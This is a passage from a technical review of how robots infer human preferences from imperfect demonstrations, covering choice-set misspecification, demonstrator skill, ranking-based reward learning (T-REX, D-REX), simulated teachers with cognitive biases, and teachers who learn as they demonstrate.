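Suppose a mug can travel straight over a laptop, around it on a 20 cm detour, or around it on a 50 cm detour. The person prefers the 20 cm detour and values the three routes at 0, 3 and 2. They can't steer a tight curve with the cursor, so they can only go straight over or take the 50 cm detour, and they choose the detour.

The robot compares this person with someone who wants to stay as far away as possible and values the routes at 0, 2 and 3. It starts with equal odds and uses the noisy-choice model with $\beta = 1$. If it assumes all three routes were available, one wide detour raises the probability of "stay far away" to 73%, and five raise it to 99%. If it knows the neat detour was out of reach, the same trips raise it to only 52% and 60%. More trips make the robot more confident in the false preference, as with the systematic biases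 described earlier, even though the person's judgement is sound.

A teacher's choice set is the set of things they could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person steering a robot with a joystick who wants to keep a coffee cup upright but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes a choice set that includes every amount from nothing to the whole cup, it infers that the person wanted to spill the coffee. The robot makes this mistake at every positive value of $\beta$, so treating the teacher as noisier doesn't correct it.

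Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when a teacher always picks the best available option, a robot that assumes the teacher has too many options can at worst become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing. It learns nothing if it assumes the demonstration was the only thing the person could have done, because every reward then explains the demonstration equally well. They conclude that it is safer to underestimate what the teacher can do.

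Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long. If someone can only tilt the cup or turn it over, and has a $\beta$ of 5, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations. The robot therefore generates alternatives that the person could probably have produced. Some are slightly distorted copies of the demonstration, and others need fewer commands or steadier ones. The alternatives usually spill more coffee than the real demonstration, which suggests that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

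They tested this with ten students who steered a physical arm with a two-axis joystick. They deliberately made the controls inadequate. In one task the robot's motion was noisy, in another the students couldn't rotate the gripper, and in the third the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task, and three learners used the same data. The learner with the invented alternatives estimated the true reward weights more accurately than one that assumed any movement was possible, and its behaviour had lower regret. It also did better than a learner that used only distorted copies. This is direct evidence about inferred rewards, but it compares learners' assumptions about a medium rather than different media.

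The advice to underestimate is less certain than the proof suggests. In randomised grid-world simulations, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* found the opposite effect on confidence. Robots that assumed too many options tended to be underconfident, but they could still behave worse. In one example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, which left it underconfident and made its behaviour worse. The largest losses in the randomised simulations came when the robot's list included a better option that the person didn't have and omitted some that the person did have.

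Another approach is to model the interface error directly. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, estimate which command a person meant to give and correct the one the device registered. In a study with ten people, this shortened the task and reduced workload and frustration. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* uses tasks with known goals to learn how people believe the controls work, then uses this to infer what they want in new tasks. The calibration phase of Ghosal and colleagues also needs a known goal, but it measures only how reliable the person is. Learning a person's beliefs about the controls can also reveal the direction of their errors.

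Even a correct model of the interface can't recover information that the interface removed. In the laptop example, a robot that accounts for the cursor's limits can still barely tell which preference the person has after one trip, because people with either preference would usually take the wide detour. It would learn more by showing the person both detours and asking which they prefer.

### Separating skill from medium

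An experiment could separate the two by having novices and experts teach in both media. Everyone would receive the same description of the preferences to teach, and would teach the same features with the same number of traces, once by moving a real arm and once by dragging its simulated copy. Half of each group would start with the real arm and half with the simulation, since practice in one may help with the other. The same learner would process all the data, and the researchers would score the learned features and rewards on the same set of states against the same formulas.

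With invented error scores, where lower is better, the results might be:

| Teacher | Physical arm | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Novice | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The gap between experts on the real arm and novices in the simulator is 0.30, of which 0.10 comes from inexperience and 0.20 from the simulator. Experts lose only 0.05 in the simulator, so their loss would be a poor guide to how much novices lose there.

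The researchers could then fit $\beta$ separately for each person and medium and run the learner again. The fit would need separate calibration tasks with known goals. If the rewards learned from novices improved substantially, part of the original error would have come from the learner's assumptions about them.

The simulated arm differs from the real one in what people see, how they control it and whether they can touch it. A third condition, in which people steer the real arm with the same mouse while watching it through a camera on the same screen, would help to separate the effects of these differences. If novices did as badly in this condition as in the simulator, making the simulation more realistic would probably not help much, and the designers should work on the mouse and the screen instead.

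The main difficulty would be finding enough experts. A simple comparison needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between Bobu and colleagues' experts and novices. Few laboratories have access to 64 people who know a particular learning algorithm well. Researchers could instead recruit novices and randomly choose half of them for several hours of training in how the algorithm learns, without letting them practise on either arm. This would test only one kind of expertise, but random assignment would ensure that the trained group was not systematically more experienced with robots or computer mice.

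## Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

A robot that copies skilled people usually does better than one that copies unskilled people, though poor demonstrations sometimes improve a copied policy and good ones sometimes ruin it. Nearly all the evidence on demonstrator skill comes from studies of copying. The main exception is a group of methods that infer a reward from imperfect attempts ranked from best to worst.

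### Copying people with different experience

In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, nine people from one university's computing and engineering community, three at each of three levels of experience, guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to touch a target, close a box, press two pegs and draw an S. The researchers trained four algorithms on each person's demonstrations and ran the learned skills from four starting positions. Online workers then rated all 720 videos from 0 to 3 for how efficiently and safely the robot had completed the task.

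Robots taught by more experienced people got higher ratings (p = .0389), and the pattern was similar for all four algorithms. Only the low and high groups differed significantly. Because the medium and high groups did not, the researchers suggest that general knowledge of robots may matter more than practice in guiding an arm by hand. This is little more than a guess, since each group had only three people and the medium group did not differ significantly from the low group either. Participants could repeat a demonstration until they were satisfied, and the researchers kept only the last attempt, so first attempts would probably have shown a larger gap. The experts in the 2026 study by Yamaguchi and colleagues also produced better policies than the novices.

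Several studies of mixed skill use robomimic, a set of robot tasks and demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021. Some of the demonstrations come from six people, sorted into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) reproduces robomimic's scores for a simulated arm that must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The copying method behind these scores uses recent states as well as the current one.

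| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Success of the copied policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 66.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0% |
| All six people | 300 | 78.0% |

On one robomimic task, a policy trained on a hundred demonstrations from the better operators outperformed one trained on two hundred from everyone else. But adding the worst demonstrations to the best ones raised the success rate by seven percentage points, and the policy trained on all the demonstrations did best. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, summarise robomimic as showing that it helps to leave out the worst demonstrations, but on this task leaving them out lowered the success rate.

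The table can't show whether bad demonstrations are as useful as more good ones, because adding each group also increased the amount of data. Robomimic has a separate set of 200 demonstrations from one proficient person. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mandlekar and colleagues found that policies trained on a single proficient person's demonstrations did better than those trained on much larger mixed datasets.

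### When good demonstrations conflict

Suppose one person carries a mug around the left side of a laptop and another carries it around the right. Both routes are good, but a policy that minimises its average squared distance from the demonstrated actions will carry the mug between them, over the laptop.

The two demonstrations would not conflict for a reward learner with the feature "distance from the laptop", since both people keep the same distance. If the learner also had a feature for left and right, it would infer that the side doesn't matter. Such conflicts are mainly a problem for methods that copy demonstrations.

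Gandhi and colleagues measured how much another person's demonstrations can harm a policy. A policy trained on 25 demonstrations of putting a hammer in a drawer succeeded 24.7% of the time. After the researchers added five demonstrations from one more person and retrained it, its success rate ranged from 4.0% to 38.0%, depending on the person.

Differences in style and skill are hard to separate in these results. On the square nut task, the two people whose data lowered the success rate were robomimic's "okay" operators, so they may have been worse at it. An experiment with a physical arm separates the two more convincingly. The robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, and it succeeded 60% of the time after 15 demonstrations from someone who always tilted the pan forwards. Four other people then guided the arm by hand and added five demonstrations each. Some tilted the pan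 sideways, which is also reasonable. The retrained policies succeeded 30% of the time on average, and in one failed attempt the robot moved sideways and forwards at once.

The same four people then tried again with help. They watched the original policy perform the task, saw a green or red light as they moved, and had to redo demonstrations that differed too much from the policy. The light turned red when the robot was confident about what to do and the person did something else. In unfamiliar situations, the robot accepted any action. With these demonstrations, the average success rate was 85%. Everyone did the unguided round first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

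Filtering out conflicting actions afterwards was less effective. On the hammer task, the filtered policies that used data from the two least compatible people succeeded 12.0% and 4.0% of the time, well below the original policy's 24.7%. These figures don't support Gandhi and colleagues' claim that filtering brought performance at least back to that of the original policy.

The guided method treats the first demonstrator's style as correct. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong when people have real preferences, such as whether to pour the milk or the cereal first. A learner that discards every departure from the first person's style could learn a very reliable policy that most of its users dislike.

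### Saving the good parts of bad demonstrations

Sojib and colleagues filter demonstrations by subtask, because a novice who fumbles a coffee pod may still close the lid of the machine well. Their method first learns what most demonstrations have in common, then splits each one into steps such as picking up the pod and inserting it. It discards the steps that stray furthest from that common pattern and trains a policy on the rest.

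The researchers tested the subtask filter on demonstrations from five lay people aged 31 to 61, none with a technical or gaming background, who steered a simulated arm with a spacemouse. Long tasks tired them, and many of their demonstrations were so flawed that policies trained on lay data often never succeeded. For the main comparison, the researchers mixed 20 or 30 lay demonstrations with 30 or 40 from an expert. Averaged over four tasks, policies trained to copy the demonstrations succeeded 65% of the time with all the data, 71% without the demonstrations known to be bad, and 73% with the subtask filter. The two-point gain over removing whole demonstrations is too small to show that keeping their good parts helped.

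The gain looked much larger on a physical arm, where success rose from 15% with all the data to 70%. But two of the researchers had produced the bad demonstrations by imitating common mistakes, because they thought collecting real ones was unsafe. A policy trained only on the 40 good demonstrations also scored 15%, while a filter that removes whole demonstrations scored 45%, even though a perfect version of that filter would keep exactly those 40. So results seem to vary a good deal between training runs or depend on details of the filter.

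*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) collects fewer full demonstrations. The robot works on its own, and a person takes over when it is about to fail. The robot then trains on the corrections and tries again. Across eight tasks, 100 episodes with corrections raised the average success rate from 25.6% to 93.9%, compared with 58.3% for 100 additional expert demonstrations.

Three operators with different amounts of experience also taught a robot to hang a mug in this way. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of time they spent in control fell from 34.6% to 19.9% for one, from 16.1% to 11.8% for another, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. This suggests that the robot improved with all three teachers, although an operator who misses mistakes would also intervene less. It doesn't show that the three final policies were equally good.

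### Estimating each person's skill

If a robot knows who gave each demonstration, it can try to work out whom to trust. Beliaev and colleagues call their method ILEED, after the initials of the paper's title. It assumes that person $i$ in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i(s)$ is the person's skill in that state, between 0 and 1. Someone with a skill of 1 follows the best policy, and someone with a skill of 0 acts at random. For continuous movements, lower skill instead means a wider spread around the best action.

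The learner's estimate of a person's skill can vary by state because it combines two lists of numbers. One describes which abilities a state requires, and the other describes how much of each ability the person has. The learner multiplies the matching entries, adds the results and converts the total to a skill estimate between 0 and 1. Without labels showing who is skilled, training adjusts the policy and both lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. People whose actions fit the shared policy get higher skill estimates, which give their actions more influence on the policy.

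For example, three people show a robot which way to go at a fork. One has an estimated skill of 0.9 there, and the other two have 0.1. The skilled person chooses the correct direction 95% of the time, and the others 55% of the time. If the skilled person goes left and the other two go right, a robot that copies the majority goes right, but under this model the odds favour left by about 13 to 1.

ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, but most of these tests did not use its separate skill estimates for each state. Beliaev and colleagues found that these estimates did not help on human data, so they gave each person a single skill value there. They estimated skill by state in only one experiment, in which simulated demonstrators had to complete three small tasks in a row. Each demonstrator was an expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random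 in the other two. The average demonstrator scored 0.40 out of 1, the best scored 0.44, and ILEED scored 0.70 by combining their strengths. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

The results on human data are harder to explain. On the square nut task, ILEED improved on the method in the table by 7 to 8 points when all the data came from one pair of similarly skilled operators, by 3 to 4 points with two pairs, and not at all with all six operators. If ILEED's advantage came from distinguishing skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should have been largest in the most mixed group. The gain may have shrunk because larger datasets leave less room for improvement, but these figures are weak evidence that the skill estimates were responsible for the gains.

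A test with chess endgames is better evidence that the skill estimates reflect actual skill. The test used players divided into five groups by rating, and the learner was not told which group was strongest. Its estimates put all five groups in the right order, although they ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

Like the noisy-choice model, ILEED treats a bad teacher as a random one. It can provably recover the best policy under certain conditions, which include that the abilities each state requires are known in advance and that demonstrators err in the way the formula describes. If most novices make the same mistake, the shared policy may learn it, and a person who does the task correctly will then look unskilled.

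### What ranked failures reveal

Ranking demonstrations can, at least in principle, teach a robot something that nobody has shown it, which copying even their best parts can't do. Suppose a person tries three times to steer a mug past a laptop and passes it at 2, 5 and 9 cm, all of which are too close. A robot that copies these attempts will pass at about 5 cm. A standard reward learner may even infer that the person likes to pass near the laptop, since they could have taken a much wider path and never did.

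Now the person ranks the attempts: 9 cm was best, then 5, then 2. The robot considers two rewards, one that rises by 0.5 for every centimetre from the laptop and one that falls by 0.5. It treats the ranking as three comparisons and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each:

| Comparison | Difference in distance | Probability if further is better | Probability if closer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
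| 9 cm beats 5 cm | 4 cm | 88% | 12% |
| 5 cm beats 2 cm | 3 cm | 82% | 18% |
| 9 cm beats 2 cm | 7 cm | 97% | 3% |

Together, the comparisons favour "further is better" by about 1,100 to 1. A robot that optimises this reward will pass at more than 9 cm, which is better than anything the person demonstrated.

The ranking suggests that more distance is better but doesn't show how much is enough. A reward that keeps rising with distance fits the three attempts well, and so does one that levels off at 12 cm. With the first reward, the robot might carry the mug around the edge of the room. The inference that more distance is better can also be wrong. If the wider attempts were also slower, a preference for slow movement would explain the ranking just as well.

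T-REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, applies this idea to whole trajectories. People rank the demonstrations, and T-REX trains a neural network to give higher-ranked ones a higher total reward. The robot then practises by trial and error to maximise that reward. Besides the recorded demonstrations, the method requires someone to rank them and a simulator or real environment for the robot to practise in.

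### Ranking by added noise

D-REX, also from Brown and colleagues in 2019, generates the ranking automatically. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) describes its steps. The robot first learns a policy by copying the demonstrations. It then runs that policy several times, replacing a growing share of the actions with random ones, and ranks the runs on the assumption that more noise always makes the behaviour worse. Finally, it learns a reward from the ranking with the same kind of comparison formula.

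D-REX works only if noise makes the demonstrator's own faults worse. If someone demonstrates running too slowly and random actions slow the robot down further, the ranking favours running faster. But someone might always carry the mug past the laptop at a distance of 5 cm when they would prefer 20 cm. Noise moves the copied path both nearer to the laptop and further away, and D-REX ranks all the noisy paths below the original. It may therefore learn that 5 cm is ideal, whereas a person ranking the same paths would put those further from the laptop first.

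Chen and colleagues object instead that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. They prove that, with three trajectories, D-REX's training gives the middle one a reward exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore lead to the same three rewards as levels of 0%, 1% and 100%. The proof assumes that each trajectory's reward can take any value. But a network that scores states would have trouble giving very different total rewards to two nearly identical trajectories, so the problem is probably milder in practice.

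To find out what noise really does, they added it to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. Performance fell along an S-shaped curve whose steepness and position depended on the task. Their method, self-supervised reward regression, fits such a curve as follows:

1. An IRL algorithm learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations.
2. The robot adds different amounts of noise to the policy and scores the results with the rough reward.
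3. It fits an S-shaped curve to these scores, which smooths out some of the errors in the rough reward.
4. It trains a new reward to match the curve, then learns a new policy from that reward.

The two methods were compared on three simulated robots whose true rewards were known. The correlations in the table are direct evidence about the inferred rewards, while the scores measure behaviour.

| Simulated robot | Correlation with true reward: D-REX | Correlation with true reward: reward regression | Score: best demonstration | Score: D-REX | Score: reward regression |
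|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.94 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration on all three robots. The paper's introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.80 on Hopper, but the results show that this figure is for a version that used the other method's starting policy, so much of D-REX's difficulty there came from copying the demonstrations badly. The scores are also optimistic, because the researchers trained each policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, a choice that can't be made without knowing the true reward.

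The researchers also tried the method on a physical robot arm that learned to hit a table tennis ball with topspin. They guided the arm through five deliberately mediocre strokes. The robot's successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than theirs, and it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy from the standard IRL algorithm. There was no true reward for comparison, so the result shows better behaviour but gives little evidence of how accurate the learned reward was.

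### Do people's errors look like noise?

When researchers add noise to a copied policy just to generate bad examples, the noise need not resemble human errors. The resemblance does matter when they use noise to simulate unskilled teachers. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025) state in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* that lay users' errors differ from added noise, but their results are about filtering and don't measure the difference.

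Studies of real mistakes make the claim plausible. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* describes a 2016 project in which people failed to grasp objects, bumped the arm into shelves and pushed things too far, then tried to recover. The researchers kept these mistakes in the training data, including the failed attempts, and report that the robot learned to correct its own mistakes. A simulated teacher that occasionally acts at random also has to recover, but usually from a small nudge rather than a dropped object. A filter that removes everything unusual may remove these recoveries. In one demonstration that Sojib and colleagues examined, the moment when the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright was among the most unusual.

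Different people can also make the same mistake. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) looked for shared errors among people who were learning how a robot behaves. On some tests, most of those who answered wrongly chose the same wrong path. The study doesn't show how common such errors are, because the participants weren't teaching a robot and the researchers deliberately picked tests with a dominant error. But independent random noise would rarely produce shared errors, and methods that rely on the majority can't guard against them.

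Chen and colleagues cite five faults in human demonstrations that Kaiser and colleagues listed in 1995: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, too narrow a range of situations, and a wrong intention. Random actions can imitate unnecessary movements, but not a narrow range of situations, such as when someone only ever demonstrates with the laptop on the left.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether artificial teachers err like real ones. In simulation, twenty students steered a car through an intersection, balanced a pole and drove around a racetrack. The researchers also created artificial teachers by adding three kinds of noise to the best actions. Real and artificial demonstrations earned similar average rewards (12.3 and 13.1 for the intersection, 30.3 and 26.6 for the pole). Sagheb and Losey don't claim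 that this makes the errors alike, and similar averages can't show that, because a person who errs on a random quarter of trips can have the same average as one who errs whenever the laptop is on the left.

The choice of noise also affected which learning method did best. The paper's method assumes that the teacher may have meant an action close to the one they gave, and looks for a simple policy that fits these nearby actions. It copied real people better on average than four alternatives. One alternative, which learns mainly from the most common actions, sometimes did better when the artificial teacher gave the perfect action most of the time and a disturbed one otherwise. With that kind of teacher, the most common action is always correct. Developers who tested only on such noise could easily pick a method that does worse with real people.

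## Simulated teachers with known biases

Chan and colleagues gave simulated teachers systematic biases instead of random errors and measured how accurately a learner could infer the teachers' rewards. They used simulations, though human teachers would have been ideal, because people's true rewards are unknown and an experimenter can't choose which bias a person has. People have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

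### Biases as changes to the planning equation

A perfect planner judges each situation by looking ahead. The usual formula for this is the Bellman update:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

The value $V$ of a situation $s$ is the value of the best action $a$ available there. To value an action, the planner adds the immediate reward $r$ to the discounted value of each situation $s'$ the action could lead to, then averages these totals, weighting each by its probability $P$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The planner starts with rough values and repeats the update until they stop changing.

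Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation:

| Part of the equation | Bias | How they changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random choice | Better actions are only more likely, as in the noisy-choice model with parameter β |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale; a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
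| Probabilities | Optimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale; a negative ω gives pessimism |
| Rewards | Loss aversion | Shrink large gains and losses with a logarithm, then multiply losses by c |
| Adding present and future | Attention to extremes | Count the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Discount or number of updates | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or stop after looking h steps ahead |

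They also included hyperbolic discounting, in which the teacher discounts the near future steeply and the distant future only slightly.

For example, a person can carry a mug over a laptop or around it. The short route over the laptop gives an immediate reward of 1 for the time saved, but has a 10% chance of a later spill, which gives a reward of −5. The long route always gives 0.7. Without discounting, the short route is worth 0.5 on average, so a perfect teacher goes around.

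| Teacher | Apparent value of the short route | Apparent value of the long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50 | 0.70 | Long |
| Noisy (β = 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 | Long on 55% of trips |
| Illusion of control (n = 2) | 0.94 | 0.70 | Short |
| Optimistic (ω = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.70 | Short |
| Loss-averse (c = 2) | 0.33 | 0.53 | Long |
| Short-sighted (h = 1) | 1.00 | 0.70 | Short |

All six teachers have the same true reward. Three of them take the short route every time, and a learner that accounts only for noise would conclude that they hardly mind spills. The loss-averse teacher agrees with the perfect one here, but would still take the long route if it were worth only 0.45, when a perfect teacher would take the short one.

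### A biased teacher can reveal more than a perfect one

Chan and colleagues tested the biases in 20 randomly generated environments. Each had ten situations and two actions, and each action could lead to two situations. Three situations carried a reward, each with four possible values, which makes 64 possible combinations. The learner received 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. It was given the type and strength of the teacher's bias. The score was log loss, which would be 4.16 for a learner that assigned equal probability to all 64 combinations.

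Every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward more accurately than it did from a perfect teacher (p < .001 for each, at 30 steps). The researchers had expected perfect teachers to be the most informative. Inference was most accurate with optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and noise at β = 10. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

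The p-values add little, because the researchers picked the best strength of each bias from the same data, and with so many simulated runs almost any difference would be significant. The label "illusion of control" is misleading for the setting that did well. At n = 0.1, a teacher treats a 90% chance as if it were 55%, which is closer to a sense of helplessness. Loss aversion may have been the exception because a loss-averse teacher in this model still plans perfectly, but for a reshaped reward.

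The results were similar in a small grid world with icy ground, a hole and two cells that held rewards. In one example, the far reward was worth 4 and the near one was worth either 1 or 0. A perfect teacher detoured around the hole to the far reward either way, so the path gave no information about the near one's value. A teacher who looked only five steps ahead went to the near reward if it was worth 1 but not if it was worth 0.

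Chan and colleagues then simulated a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars while staying close to a target speed. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much the target speed mattered. A learner that ignored the driving would give the true reward a 25% chance, which is a log loss of 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
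|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |

(The last column converts the average log loss back into a probability.)

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one the driver had. With a shorter horizon, the driver merged if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if speed mattered a lot. The four rewards still produced only two kinds of behaviour, so the learner could not fully identify the reward.

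The "rational" driver in this test planned only seven steps ahead, which is 0.7 seconds if its planning steps were the same length as the simulation's, a tenth of a second. A driver who planned ten seconds ahead might also behave differently under the four rewards. The experiment shows that a shorter horizon can be more informative, but it doesn't compare short-sighted drivers with good human ones.

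A second learning method, which estimates the reward weights directly, also did better with short-sighted drivers. The similarity between its weights and the true ones was 0.350 at seven steps, 0.940 at five and 0.999 at three, where 1 means the two agree up to scale. These figures are optimistic because the researchers started the method's search at the true weights. When they scored how well a car would drive with the learned reward, five steps (0.981) beat three (0.939), so the most accurate reward did not produce the best driving.

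### Why mistakes carry information

Suppose a teacher chooses between two options, and the first is better by either 1 or 2 units of reward. A perfect chooser picks the first option every time in both cases, so a learner can't tell from the choices how large the gap is. At β = 1, a noisy chooser picks the first option 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. Because mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, the learner can use their frequency to estimate how strongly the teacher prefers the first option.

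A robot that only had to repeat the same choice wouldn't need to know the size of the gap. But suppose it later has to decide whether to take a gamble in which it gains the size of the gap with 40% probability and otherwise loses 1. The gamble's expected value is −0.2 if the gap is 1 and +0.2 if it is 2. Chan and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a robot may need the exact reward to act well when its environment changes.

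They also prove two propositions about how much a teacher's policy can reveal:

- There are environments of any size in which a perfect teacher's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while the policy of some imperfect teacher, who never acts at random, reveals it completely.
- There are two-option choices, with as many possible rewards as one likes, in which a perfect teacher's policy reveals nothing and a noisy teacher's policy reveals the reward completely.

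The imperfect teacher in the first proposition is contrived, as Chan and colleagues admit. One action is always best in these environments, but the teacher ignores this and uses its actions as a code, with a different pattern for each reward. The second proposition is more relevant because it uses the standard noisy-choice model. Its proof extends the two-option example to more possible gaps. It works because each gap leads to a different probability of choosing the better option.

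Both propositions are only existence claims. They also concern the teacher's full policy, the exact probability of every action in every situation, which a learner can only estimate from the choices it sees. To tell whether the gap is 1 or 2, the learner needs about 40 choices before it can expect odds of 20 to 1 for the right answer. To tell whether the gap is 5 or 6, it needs well over a thousand, because the noisy teacher picks the better option 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6.

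The learner must also know β, because the choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap.

### The cost of treating bias as noise

A wrong model of the teacher can be worse than having no data. Suppose one reward is three steps away and another is eight steps away. One is worth 1 and the other 4, and the learner thinks either is equally likely to be the larger. The teacher looks only four steps ahead, so it misses the far reward and always goes to the near one.

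A learner that is given the teacher's horizon assigns each arrangement a 50% chance after any number of trips, because the teacher would behave the same way in both. Its log loss stays at 0.69. A learner that assumes a noisy teacher with β = 1 assigns a 95% chance to "the near reward is worth 4" after one trip. That conclusion is wrong half the time, and the average log loss is 1.55, rising to 7.5 after five trips.

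The learner doesn't need the teacher's exact horizon to avoid this. If it assumes that the teacher looks six steps ahead, it still correctly treats the far reward as beyond the teacher's horizon. It goes wrong only if it assumes a horizon of eight or more steps.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in their random environments. Treating every teacher as noisy with β = 10 reduced accuracy by much more than the differences between correctly modelled biases, and could leave the learner worse off than if it had skipped inference. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed noise, as did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon. Treating a biased driver as noisy was also very harmful in the driving simulation.

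An approximate model of the bias was therefore often enough for the learner to do better than it would by assuming noise. Chan and colleagues say the learner still needs a precise model to do better than it would with a perfect teacher. This makes their first finding harder to use than their second.

The choice of β may also have caused part of the damage, since a fixed β of 10 may have been too high for the teachers. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two problems by giving simulated teachers several of the same biases and comparing three learners. One used β = 1, one fitted β in a calibration phase, and one was given the true bias. Each learned from five demonstrations in a grid world and was scored by the regret of its resulting behaviour.

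Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted teachers and for those who attended to extremes, but not for optimistic ones. One reason is that calibration assumes a teacher's β is the same for every goal. The best-fitting β hardly changed with the reward for a short-sighted teacher, but changed a lot for an optimistic one. The learner that knew the true bias often did much better than the one with the fitted β, so overconfidence was only part of the problem.

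When the teachers were extremely short-sighted, the noisy-choice model could reproduce their behaviour closely, but it could do so about equally well with any of the candidate rewards. Even with a good fit, then, the learner couldn't tell what the teacher wanted.

Knowing the type of bias is a strong assumption. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases cannot be detected from actions alone if the observer doesn't know how the environment works. For example, suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the person mistakes half of its failures for successes. The person then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 75% of the time. Chan and colleagues' learner avoids this ambiguity because it is given both the bias and a model of the environment.

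### Teachers who learn as they demonstrate

Unlike all these simulated teachers, novices improve. Someone new to steering a robot arm will make different mistakes on the tenth attempt than on the first. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates teachers who start out knowing nothing about the environment and update their estimates of each action after every demonstration.

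In the simplest example, one button on a machine usually delivers an apple and another usually delivers a banana, but sometimes the machine delivers the wrong fruit. A teacher who doesn't know which button delivers which fruit presses one at random, so the first press reveals nothing about their preference. The next press does, because a teacher who got an apple and liked it will tend to press the same button again, while one who wanted a banana will tend to switch.

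To put numbers on this, suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β is 1. After one fruit, the novice expects the same fruit from that button again and has no opinion about the other button. The table shows how many bits of information two presses contain about which fruit the teacher prefers, where 1 bit would settle the question:

| How often the machine delivers the wrong fruit | Teacher who knows the buttons | Novice |
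|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.16 |

At 50%, the buttons make no difference, so a teacher who knows this has no reason to prefer either button. The novice doesn't know this yet and still reacts to each fruit. The learner can use these reactions only if it sees which fruit came out.

The learner in the experiments modelled a separate teacher for each possible reward. After every demonstration, it worked out what each teacher would have learned, then checked how well the next demonstration fitted. In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, novices were more informative than experienced teachers when both were fairly noisy (β = 2), but less informative when both were reliable (β = 10). In small random environments, a single demonstration from a novice contained less information than one from an experienced teacher, but a long series contained more, because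 the novice's changes of behaviour gave evidence about many aspects of the reward while the experienced teacher kept giving evidence about the same one.

The benefit disappears if the learner doesn't expect the teacher to improve. Giles and Chan paired noisy novices with a learner that assumed a fixed level of skill, and after 181 demonstrations the probability it assigned to the true reward was only slightly above the initial 4%. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced teacher as a novice, was about as bad. But the learner did not need an exact model of how the teacher learns. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how much each simulated novice judged an action by the rewards that actually followed. When the true setting was 0.5, the learner assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed setting from 0 to 0.8.

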